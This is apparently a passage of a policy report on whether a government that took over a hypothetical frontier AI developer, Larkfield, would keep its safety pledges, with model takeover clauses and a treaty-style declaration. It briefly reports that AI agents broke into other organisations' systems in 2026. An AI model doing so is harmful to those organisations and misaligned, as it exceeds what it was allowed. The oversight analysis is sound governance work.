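TII, G42 and Zhipu already had a state behind them when they signed, so they are a limited guide to Larkfield's case. Larkfield signed as a private company, and its new owner had no part in the decision.

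Abu Dhabi could have stopped TII from signing and probably could have stopped G42, so it presumably saw little harm in the commitments, or some benefit in joining companies like Google and Microsoft. G42 then wrote its framework knowing who its investors and chairman were, and is unlikely to have included a promise they found unacceptable.

Unlike the owners of G42 and TII, Larkfield's owner takes over a framework that other people wrote for a private company, and it may have taken over the company because it wants the model that the framework holds back. G42's record probably understates how hard it would be to combine state ownership with a safety framework at Larkfield. TII's failure to publish a framework could overstate the difficulty, because TII never had one for a new owner to keep. Larkfield already has the document, the staff who wrote it and a habit of testing against it, so its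 owner would have to decide to stop following it.

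## Whether a government would honour, adopt or drop the pledges

Larkfield's new owner could honour, adopt or drop each promise. Honouring a promise here means keeping it without being obliged to. Adopting it means making it the state's own through a law, an order or a declaration. Dropping it means revoking it or letting it lapse. A government may well honour some of the five promises and drop others, and it may change its mind later.

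The American and British governments have already made similar choices about pledges from companies they didn't own. They would probably do a little worse as owners than that record suggests, because a government that turns a company's pledge into law restricts somebody else, whereas Larkfield's owner would be restricting itself.

### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration presented the companies' voluntary commitments as a first step. In its September 2023 fact sheet, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, it said it was moving "urgently on regulatory action" while working with the companies. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered much the same issues.

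Some of that regulation came on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The companies had promised to share information about risks with the government, and the order made part of this compulsory. A developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report its plans and safeguards, and hand over the results of tests in which experts tried to get the model to do harm. But companies never had to run any particular test or report any particular capability, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

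President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, dropping the part of the pledges that the previous administration had adopted. The reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* treats the revocation as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. The companies' own commitments remained in writing, but no federal regulation replaced them.

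### Agreements to test models before release

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before and after release. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, noted that the full agreements were not public. The announcement also didn't specify which results would count as worrying, or what would happen if a company ignored one. Britain's institute was relying on an even looser pledge. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given the institute access by June 2024, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had let it test anything before launch.

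The testing agreements survived the change of administration that ended Biden's order. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and that September both companies described their continuing work with it and its British counterpart. Neither government turned the agreements into a legal duty. Haven recorded that Britain's new Labour government intended to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models, but the government had not passed such a law by autumn 2026.

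The agreements probably survived because the government learned about dangerous models early and gave up almost nothing, while the companies did most of the work. Under Larkfield's agreement with the foreign institute, the company's new owner would instead be giving away information about its own model. The survival of the American agreements is therefore weak evidence that the foreign institute would keep its access.

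### The 2026 order on review before release

The Trump administration returned to testing on 2 June 2026 with an executive order on advanced AI and security. The lobbying firm BGR writes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Trump had rejected a draft on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version of that draft, but Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

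Under the order, developers can give the government a new model to review before they release it, for 30 days according to BGR. The National Security Agency runs the benchmarks, which are classified (Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026)). The order also states that it creates no mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model (Pillsbury 2026). The government thus repeated, in a new form, a promise that companies had already made to its testing institute, but didn't make it law.

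White House officials met the leading developers in early August to clarify how the system would work, but did not publish the resulting framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported complaints from smaller companies. In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to release the framework, arguing that "it is essential that public oversight of the government exists" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Officials who would not publish a voluntary procedure for testing companies' models would be unlikely to be more open about a model the government controlled.

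### The White House Accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories of the one-page Accord agree to four layers of oversight: monitoring their models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into computer systems, having an internal team check that this monitoring works, hiring an outside auditor or evaluator, and making an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have no common testing method. The Accord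 comes closest to the fifth of Larkfield's five promises, on outside testing. None of the four layers includes a risk threshold or a promise to withhold a model.

The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops (The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026)). The administration has shown little interest in doing so. The vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026)). Trump then created a task force to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027. Part of its job is to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026)).

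Even so, officials have followed up on the Accord more closely than a purely ceremonial document would need. The task force met the signatories on 3 December, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists the dates they agreed. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

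On the day of that meeting, the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge a company's AI compliance programme. The guidance emphasises monitoring and independent testing, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). It does not legally require either, but a company under investigation would be wise to have both. In *What's In A Name?* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter expects commitments like the Accord to shape, over time, what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

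In October the task force warned developers that they had to report security incidents or face consequences. In November it recommended that agencies limit companies' liability for such incidents for twelve months to encourage reporting (Bloomberg, relayed in Arabic by Shorouk News).

At least one signatory, OpenAI, has acted. It signed agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November and cited the Accord as one reason (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised more in September, when he said evaluators would get the same access as employees. The Accord may have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet than the one Altman had set.

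Congress could still turn the Accord into law. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, contains many of the same measures, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to add wider incident reporting and to leave stricter state laws in force, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The rewritten bill would clash with the White House's legislative framework, which would override state AI laws and create no new regulator (AGORA, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, 2026).

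From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed such a law and every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

| Pledge | What the government did | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Made some reporting compulsory, then revoked the order | Adopted in part, then dropped |
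| Testing agreements with the US and UK institutes | Kept using them, without a statute | Honoured |
| Access before release, 2026 order | Offered a new voluntary procedure | Repeated |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Set dates and issued guidance for prosecutors | Repeated; a law is possible |

So far, US states have adopted the pledges in the most durable form. California, New York and Illinois wrote companies' safety frameworks into law, and in October California also created a process for validating AI auditors. But states have little power over a federal laboratory, so these laws are a better guide to private developers than to Larkfield after a takeover.

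### Why a new owner might keep the promises

Fear of an accident is probably the strongest reason for a government to keep the pledges. The administration that revoked Biden's testing duties built its own review system about sixteen months later, which Crowell & Moring link to the cybersecurity risks of the newest models. The Accord followed a summer in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. If Larkfield's model did something similar under state ownership, the government couldn't blame the accident on a company's carelessness.

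The promises about security, testing and publication are also more likely to survive through habit, since routine commitments outlasted a change of management at Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Kumtor mine. Habit does little to preserve the promise to stop, because stopping always requires a decision by senior leaders.

The foreign institute's access depends more on what its government can offer. The home government could have more to lose by refusing an ally that shares intelligence with it or hosts Larkfield's data centres. If the state suddenly closes its laboratory to allies, they may also assume it has something to hide.

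A president can win praise immediately by announcing that Larkfield will keep its framework, and gives up nothing until the framework gets in the way. Such announcements are therefore likely, but they are weak evidence that the government will keep the pledges. At Larkfield the framework would get in the way immediately, because the model the government wants has already exceeded the threshold.

### Why it might abandon them

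Rivalry with other countries is the most obvious reason for a government to drop the pledges. The task force exists partly to ensure that the United States continues to lead in AI, and a government that took over Larkfield to stay ahead of another country would regard every month of testing as lost time. Rivalry threatens the first promise most, but it gives the government a reason to strengthen the fourth, because theft could give a rival the lead.

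Secrecy weakens the second, third and fifth promises even if the owner has no objection to safety. Officials could test the model thoroughly and act on the results without telling anyone outside. People who worry mainly about accidents might accept that, but those who relied on the pledges to know what Larkfield was doing would lose nearly all of that information.

Commanders also dislike limits they don't control. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon when it rejected Anthropic's two limits on military use, now helps lead the White House task force. Officials who rejected a private company's veto seem unlikely to keep that company's threshold once the government owns it.

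A new administration can undo whatever its predecessor decided as the company's owner. Biden's AI order had more legal force than the companies' pledges, and his successor still revoked it with a signature. A later president might also restore a threshold that an earlier one had dropped, but by then the model might already be in use.

### Would a state project be safer?

Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government could keep to safety thresholds more reliably than companies do. She imagines the US government bringing the development of AGI (AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work) into a single project under its control, though she takes no position on whether it should. She argues that companies' thresholds are unreliable because each company fears that a less careful one will overtake it, and she cites the clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards in that situation.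 A government running the only project could set one list of "pause thresholds" without worrying that stopping would reward a careless domestic competitor.

But this removes only domestic competition. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that when tests are inconclusive, a state project might accept some risk of catastrophe because it fears being overtaken by adversaries. She adds that without strong safeguards, the organisation's incentives will favour the people with the least cautious assessments. Her argument is strongest if a government takes over every leading developer while foreign ones are far behind, and much weaker if it takes over Larkfield alone or acts because a foreign rival has caught up.

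Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a public project in which the United States and its allies would train the most advanced models jointly with companies. He thinks this could be safer, more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by large technology companies or by one nation. Allies inside the project would presumably expect to see its test results, which would protect something like Larkfield's third promise. Belfield accepts that building the institutions he proposes may take years or decades, so a government acting in a hurry would have none of them ready.

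Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue against centralisation in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They worry that a single project would concentrate power, because developers would no longer check one another. The loss of rival developers would be a particular problem for safety pledges. Today a regulator can compare one company's test results with another's, and employees who object to a decision can move to a competitor. If one state laboratory had the only models of their kind, outsiders would have nothing to compare them with, and its staff would have few places to go.

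A state project could be better able to stop development than a private company and also be harder for the public to check. The power to stop everyone at once is very valuable if the people in charge want to be careful. If they don't, outsiders will have few ways of finding out before something goes wrong, and that seems the more serious risk when the takeover began as an attempt to win a race.

### What plans for public ownership say about safety

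Most proposals for public stakes in AI companies are about sharing money. Senator Sanders's bill would also give a commission votes that it could use against harmful company decisions, but it would not oblige the commissioners to defend Larkfield's threshold. They might decide that falling behind China would harm Americans more than dropping the threshold would. Giving the government 5% of each company, as Altman has suggested, would not by itself protect or threaten any safety framework.

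Hastings-Woodhouse gives a far more detailed plan. She drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, a method in which the interviewer prepares questions but can follow up on interesting answers. It is a good way to collect ideas and objections, but it can't show that the resulting plan would work. Her seven features are:

- rules for passing warnings up to the project's leaders
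- procedures for pausing
- a board with binding authority
- internal audit and a separate team that estimates risk
- a division that follows foreign projects and prepares for diplomacy
- research on how to verify international agreements
- limits on using AI to speed up AI research

The pause procedure is closest to Larkfield's first promise. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted through one designated official. A justification might have to reach the audit and risk teams within an hour, and a credible threat would go to the board within several more hours. The president could also order a halt, but the board would have the final say on resuming. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that someone might use this power for sabotage, and relies on senior approval of longer pauses to limit the damage.

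The project would also need approval from a supermajority of the board at each major step: before the main training run, after it, before anyone inside the project uses the model, and whenever the model receives new access to data or systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is acceptably safe. If the team couldn't make the case, the project would stop. This reverses the burden of proof in Larkfield's framework, under which the company stops only if it concludes that no safeguard is enough.

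Congress would have to give the board its authority by statute. Hastings-Woodhouse chose this because earlier bodies were too weak. The Manhattan Project's scientific panel only gave advice, and the energy secretary can reject the nuclear safety board's recommendations. Even so, a president who disliked the board's decisions might try to dismiss its members, as he could a conservator.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November that Congress let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). He would also require companies to assess risks before training and to give outside evaluators access similar to employees' (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). These are proposals for regulating private companies. If the government owned Larkfield, an agency that halted its work would be acting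 against another part of the same government, so the agency's independence from the president would matter more than the wording of its powers.

### Signs in the first months

Outsiders can find out early what Larkfield's owner intends. The table lists what each choice would probably look like in the first six months.

| What to watch | Honour | Adopt | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The takeover law or order | Does not mention safety | Names the framework or sets a threshold | Lets officials override company policies |
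| The published framework | Unchanged, or revised with technical reasons | Reissued as a regulation or official policy | Removed, or ignored when new models appear |
| The first new model | Larkfield publishes its threshold result | An official with power to refuse approves it | Only a general assurance that it is safe |
| The foreign institute | Receives the model on the usual schedule | Receives a written commitment from the state | Gets no answer, or no date for an answer |
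| Outside testers | Keep their contracts and can publish bad results | Gain access by law | Lose access, or can no longer publish |
| Larkfield's safety staff | Keep their power to delay a release | Gain legal protection when they use it | Report to the people who want the model |

Of these signs, the first new model is the best test, because the owner must then delay something it wants, publish something awkward, or visibly do neither. The foreign institute would also know within weeks whether it still had access, though everyone else might learn this only from a leak. An unchanged website fits all three outcomes, because leaving a page online takes no action, and a speech in favour of safety is nearly as uninformative.

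### A takeover in a crisis

Suppose a foreign rival announces a model that can break into power grids. Four days later Congress passes an emergency law, and the Defense Department takes over Larkfield's laboratory. In the first week the department suspends the foreign institute's access "pending a security review" and imposes strict new rules for protecting the model weights. In the second month one of Larkfield's three outside testers receives security clearances, and the other two lose their contracts. The framework stays on the website. In the third month the defense secretary tells a committee that Larkfield's newest model "meets all applicable requirements", and a newspaper reports that the armed forces are already using it.

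The state has adopted the fourth promise and kept part of the fifth. The suspension in the first week is not strong evidence that it will drop the agreement, because even a government that meant to honour it might freeze foreign access during an emergency. A better indication will be whether anyone sets a date for the review and names who will decide. If there is still no date after three months, the institute should assume that its access will not be restored.

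The secretary's answer about the model that had exceeded Larkfield's threshold is more worrying. A secretary who was keeping the first promise could easily have said that the model was on hold or that new safeguards had reduced the risk. The phrase "applicable requirements" suggests that the threshold no longer applies. Together with the report that the model is in use, it is good evidence that the government has dropped the first promise without announcing it. The government has probably dropped the second promise too, since Larkfield has published neither a change to its framework nor a reason for one.

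### A negotiated purchase

Suppose there is no emergency. The Treasury spends nine months negotiating to buy all of Larkfield's shares, mainly because it wants the public to receive the profits. Several senior researchers say they will leave if the framework is dropped, and the institute's government asks what will happen to its agreement. The Treasury keeps Larkfield as a separate company and leaves its head of safety in place. In the second month the institute receives a smaller model on the usual schedule, and Larkfield publishes the threshold result. All three testers keep their contracts.

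The owner appears to be honouring the pledges, and for the last four promises it probably is. It wants foreign customers and needs the researchers, so it has continuing reasons to keep those promises. But nothing in the first two months has tested the promise to stop, because the smaller model was well below the threshold.

That test comes in the fifth month, when the new board considers the model that the old managers had held back. Larkfield announces a new safeguard and releases the model with a long explanation. If the outside testers have tried to defeat the safeguard and confirmed that it brings the risk below the old threshold, the government has honoured the first promise. If Larkfield has raised the threshold mainly because competitors are about to release something similar, the government has dropped the promise, even if the framework allowed the change. If the explanation cites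 tests that the outside testers have not seen, the institute should ask for the results before deciding whether the promise was honoured or dropped.

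## How to write a pledge or a takeover law so that the pledge survives

The institute has to ask Larkfield's new owner for test results because nobody wrote down what that owner would owe the institute. Better drafting could have prevented this. It can also force a government that wants to set aside a pledge to do so openly and sometimes to pay, though a determined legislature can still override almost anything a company signs.

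### Contracts that mention a takeover

A change-of-control clause sets out what happens to an agreement when one side gets a new owner. Larkfield's agreement with the institute could require any new owner to confirm in writing, within 30 days, that it will keep giving the institute access. If no confirmation arrived, the institute could collect a fixed sum that Larkfield had deposited abroad, without proving a financial loss.

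The bylaws of the Argentine oil company YPF had a clause written for a state takeover. Steptoe explains that when Argentina privatised the company in the 1990s, investors wanted assurance that they would not be stuck as minority shareholders if the state retook control. The clause therefore required anyone who acquired control to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares at an above-market price, and nobody disputes that this included the government. In 2012 Argentina expropriated 51% of the shares and made no such offer. Investors sued in New York and won $16.1 billion.

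An appeals court reversed that judgment in March 2026, with one judge dissenting. Mondaq describes two grounds. First, under Argentine law, the bylaws did not create the kind of obligation between shareholders that could support a claim for damages. Second, even if they had, Argentina's expropriation law ruled the claim out because it bars third-party lawsuits that "impede" an expropriation. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *$16 billion judgment against Argentina reversed*, the court thought that ten years of litigation and an award worth 45% of the annual national budget impeded the expropriation, even though it had happened long before. The court later refused to rehear the case, which left the US Supreme Court as the investors' only remaining route (Buenos Aires Herald's *NY court denies Burford appeal in YPF expropriation case*).

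The investors also lost against YPF itself. YPF's law firm in the case, Debevoise (2026), says the trial judge accepted that the bylaws did not oblige YPF to make Argentina comply. The institute can reduce these risks by signing its own contract that states who must obtain the new owner's confirmation and is governed by the law of a country other than Larkfield's.

The choice of law matters because a government can rewrite its own contract law but not another country's. In 1956 Greece passed a law releasing a newly merged bank from its predecessor's guarantee of some sterling bonds. English law governed the bonds, so the House of Lords held in *Adams v National Bank of Greece* (1961) that the bank still had to pay. But a clause choosing English law protects the institute's claim to money better than its access to models, because an English court could hardly make a foreign government hand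 over a model.

### Lenders, customers and veto shares

A covenant is a promise in a loan or sales contract to do or not do something while the contract lasts. Banks required the whale panel at Sakhalin-2, and Larkfield's lenders could similarly make it a default for the company to deploy a model above its threshold. Its customers could reserve the right to stop paying if it did.

The UK Treasury's *Northern Rock plc Transfer Order 2008* shows how a government can disable contract terms triggered by a takeover. Under article 12, the takeover did not count as a default on the contracts the article covered, and it gave the other parties no right to end them, demand early repayment or withhold further loans.

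But article 12 dealt only with the consequences of the transfer and of other steps connected with the Order. A careful lender would therefore tie the default to what the new owner does later, such as deploying a model without an outside test, rather than to the change of owner. The government would then need a broader override or enough money to repay the loan. An emergency order can defeat a customer's contract more directly. According to Moon, users lost all access to Anthropic's Fable model under the 2026 order restricting it, until the government let Anthropic restore access.

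A veto share lets its holder block certain decisions, no matter how many ordinary shares others own. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, a separate company received a single "founders share", with enough votes to defeat anyone who tried to take control and threaten the news agency's independence. An independent body with a similar share in Larkfield could veto any increase in the threshold. This would work fairly well against a government that bought ordinary shares but did not change the law.

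A special share held by an outside body would protect a pledge poorly against a takeover statute. The Northern Rock Foundation, the charity that received part of Northern Rock's profits, held special shares in the bank. The Order that nationalised the bank transferred them to the Treasury's nominee, along with all the other shares, and turned them into ordinary shares, regardless of the bank's articles and without anyone's approval. It also ended the deed that entitled the charity to its share of the profits, so later payments to the charity depended on a new arrangement with the government.

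### What to put in the takeover law

A legislature can protect a pledge better than the company can, because it writes the law that would otherwise override the pledge. It first has to choose how much control to take. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments could hold small, non-voting stakes and put the returns into a sovereign fund. Norway's fund, which Senator Sanders cites as a model, limits itself to 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24. If the state held only a small, non-voting stake, Larkfield's board would still decide what happened to the framework, though it might also drop it.

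If the state takes control, the takeover law can keep Larkfield's framework in place until the government publishes a replacement. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 did something similar when it merged 22 American agencies into a new department. The agencies' existing rules, permits and agreements stayed in force until someone lawfully changed them. A clause like this stops promises from lapsing by accident. But continuing the framework only preserves a document with little legal force, so the law must also make following it a legal duty.

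That duty must expressly bind the state. In *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), a prisoner with heart disease complained that people were smoking in the shared areas of his state-run prison. The Health Act 2006 banned smoking in most workplaces and listed prisons among the places where ministers could allow exemptions. The prison service had prepared for the ban assuming that it applied, but the UK Supreme Court held that the ban did not bind the Crown, which here means central government.

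British statutes bind the Crown only by express words or necessary implication. A law doesn't bind the Crown merely because it serves the public good, or because it would do more good if the government had to obey it. Lady Hale, who wrote the judgment, added that a court may consider how far the government is likely to achieve the law's purpose voluntarily. A ministry that promised to follow Larkfield's framework could therefore cite its own promise as a reason Parliament didn't need to bind it.

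American courts start from a similar presumption. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a federal agency could not use a new procedure for challenging patents, because the procedure was open only to a "person" and that word normally excludes the government. A law that binds the government may also need to say that the government can be fined. In 1992 the Court held that Ohio could not fine the Energy Department for past pollution at a uranium plant, even though federal law required the department to follow state pollution rules. Later that year Congress allowed such fines under the federal waste law, but not under the water pollution law.

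Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 is a useful but imperfect model. Section 48, which Lady Hale quoted, makes the Act's main duties binding on the Crown. But it doesn't bind the Crown to the sections that let inspectors order improvements or stop dangerous work, so a law that copied it would omit the power that Larkfield's threshold most needs. It also lets a minister exempt the Crown in the interests of "the safety of the State", but only by a formal order.

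An independent safety authority could supply the missing power to stop work. It would also need access that the ministry using the model can't restrict, as the American nuclear safety board's history shows. Lady Hale saw nothing unconstitutional in outside officers enforcing safety duties on government premises.

Lawmakers should also require the government to report changes to the pledge, since a takeover law can reduce scrutiny. Article 18 of the Northern Rock Order treated the bank as not publicly owned for freedom of information purposes. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, by contrast, a US agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress before the rule can take effect. But the Act limits judicial review, and most courts have concluded that they can't enforce this duty. Larkfield's law should therefore let a court declare an unreported change void.

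### What Egypt promised after it nationalised the Suez Canal

A state can also adopt a company's promises in a declaration to other states. Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956, and Britain, France and Israel invaded that autumn. The following April, the Egyptian government's *Déclaration sur le canal de Suez* (1957) set out how Egypt would run the canal.

Egypt promised to keep charging the tolls it had agreed with the company in 1936. It could raise them by up to 1% in any twelve months, but a larger rise would need negotiation, then arbitration if the talks failed. It also promised to carry out the company's eighth and ninth works programmes, improving them where necessary. It would give notice of changes to the canal's rules, and complaints about changes that affected the declaration's principles could go to arbitration.

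In July 1957, Egypt accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over a limited class of disputes about the 1888 treaty that guaranteed free passage through the Suez Canal (Egyptian government, 1957). A government that distrusts the Court can thus accept its authority on one subject. Egypt registered its declaration with the UN as an international instrument, but registration is weak evidence that it was one. The memorandum *Registration of the Egyptian Declaration on the Suez Canal* explains that UN officials followed the registering state's own view of what a document was.

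France objected that Egypt could cancel the declaration without anyone's consent, since it had made it alone. A later report for the United Nations notes that Egypt never modified the declaration, but that Israeli ships could not use the canal until 1979. Egypt's record is encouraging for specific promises about money and management, but much less so for a promise that helped an enemy. Egypt also earned tolls from the ships it let through and already had duties under the 1888 treaty. A government that adopted Larkfield's pledge might have no comparable reasons to keep it.

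A treaty can add inspections. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors verify it. Inspectors can count missiles at a known base, but they would struggle to find a hidden copy of Larkfield's weights. States can also leave treaties, as the United States did with this one in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it.

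### Two model clauses

A takeover law for Larkfield could contain the following clause:

> 1. Larkfield's safety framework, as published on 1 February 2025, has the force of law until a new framework replaces it under paragraph 3. It binds the state, including the armed forces, and everyone who holds Larkfield's models.
> 2. Nobody may deploy a model, or use it for anything except testing, until the Safety Authority certifies that it is below every threshold in the framework.
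> 3. The minister may replace the framework by publishing a new one with reasons and the Authority's opinion. The new framework takes effect 60 days after the minister sends it to the legislature.
> 4. If the safety of the state requires it, the head of government may exempt a named model for 30 days by an order sent to the legislature the same day. Only a new law may extend or repeat the exemption. No exemption may allow anyone to publish the weights.
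> 5. The Authority, or anyone with a contract to test Larkfield's models, may ask a court to declare a breach unlawful and stop it.

The foreign minister, who can bind the state by virtue of the office, could sign this declaration:

> Until 31 December 2031, the government will not deploy any Larkfield model that exceeds a threshold in the attached list, or allow anyone under its control to do so. "Deploy" includes use by the armed forces. The government will let the foreign institute test each model before deployment. It may change the list after giving all states its reasons and six months' notice. It makes this declaration to all states and intends to be legally bound. On condition of reciprocity, it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about this declaration.

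Suppose the defence ministry wants to use the model that exceeded Larkfield's threshold. The table shows what happens to the promise not to deploy it.

| What the government tries | Under the takeover clause | Under the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that a new safeguard is enough | The Authority must agree | The institute can test the claim, but only a court can settle a disagreement |
| Raises the threshold | Must publish its reasons and wait 60 days | Must give six months' notice |
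| Declares an emergency | Can use the model for 30 days, then needs a new law | Has no exemption, so must justify a breach |
| Uses the model secretly | Breaks the law, if anyone finds out | Breaks its promise, if another state finds out |
| Repeals or withdraws the text | Needs a vote of the legislature | Remains bound until 2032, but can change the list |

The takeover clause removes the easiest way out of Larkfield's original promise, which let the company's own managers decide that the safeguards were good enough. Paragraph 2 also covers a government that stops testing, because an untested model has no certificate. The emergency exemption is the weakest part, since the armed forces could do a great deal of damage with a dangerous model in 30 days. But without the exemption, a government facing an attack would probably ignore the whole clause. The ban on publishing weights is there because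 nobody can undo publication when the exemption expires.

In the United States, the president might still dismiss the head of the Authority, just as he could dismiss a conservator. The clause requires a new law to extend an exemption because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that a single house of Congress cannot veto an executive decision.

The takeover clause also has no effect if the government controls Larkfield through orders without passing a takeover law. To cover that case, a legislature would have to enact a version of the clause in advance. It could apply whenever a public body owns a frontier developer or tells a developer how to use a model.

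### Old thresholds and elected governments

An elected government could fairly object to being limited by a threshold that Larkfield's unelected managers chose. Thresholds also become outdated. A framework from early 2025 might forbid a model whose dangers new defences have since made manageable, and fail to cover a danger that nobody had foreseen.

These are good reasons not to freeze a framework, and in Britain, Parliament can't prevent a later Parliament from repealing its laws. But the model clause lets an elected government change the threshold for any reason it is willing to publish. The government loses only the power to change the threshold silently, or to let the officials who want the AI model judge whether it is safe. Lady Hale saw a similar advantage in presuming that statutes do bind the Crown, because the government would then have to think carefully about whether it should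 be bound, and justify any exemption.

The democratic objection is stronger against the declaration, because one government could bind the next without a vote in the legislature. The declaration therefore expires, and a new government can change the list after six months. A legislature could also insist on approving the declaration first. These concessions weaken the promise, but the institute's government might accept a weaker promise if the home state is more likely to keep it.

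A frightened legislature could also repeal the takeover clause quickly. The British Parliament passed the 2025 steel law in a single day, and Larkfield's home legislature could act just as fast if a rival country announced a dangerous model. It would be entitled to do so, but its members would have to vote, on the record, to let the government use a model that had failed its developer's safety tests.
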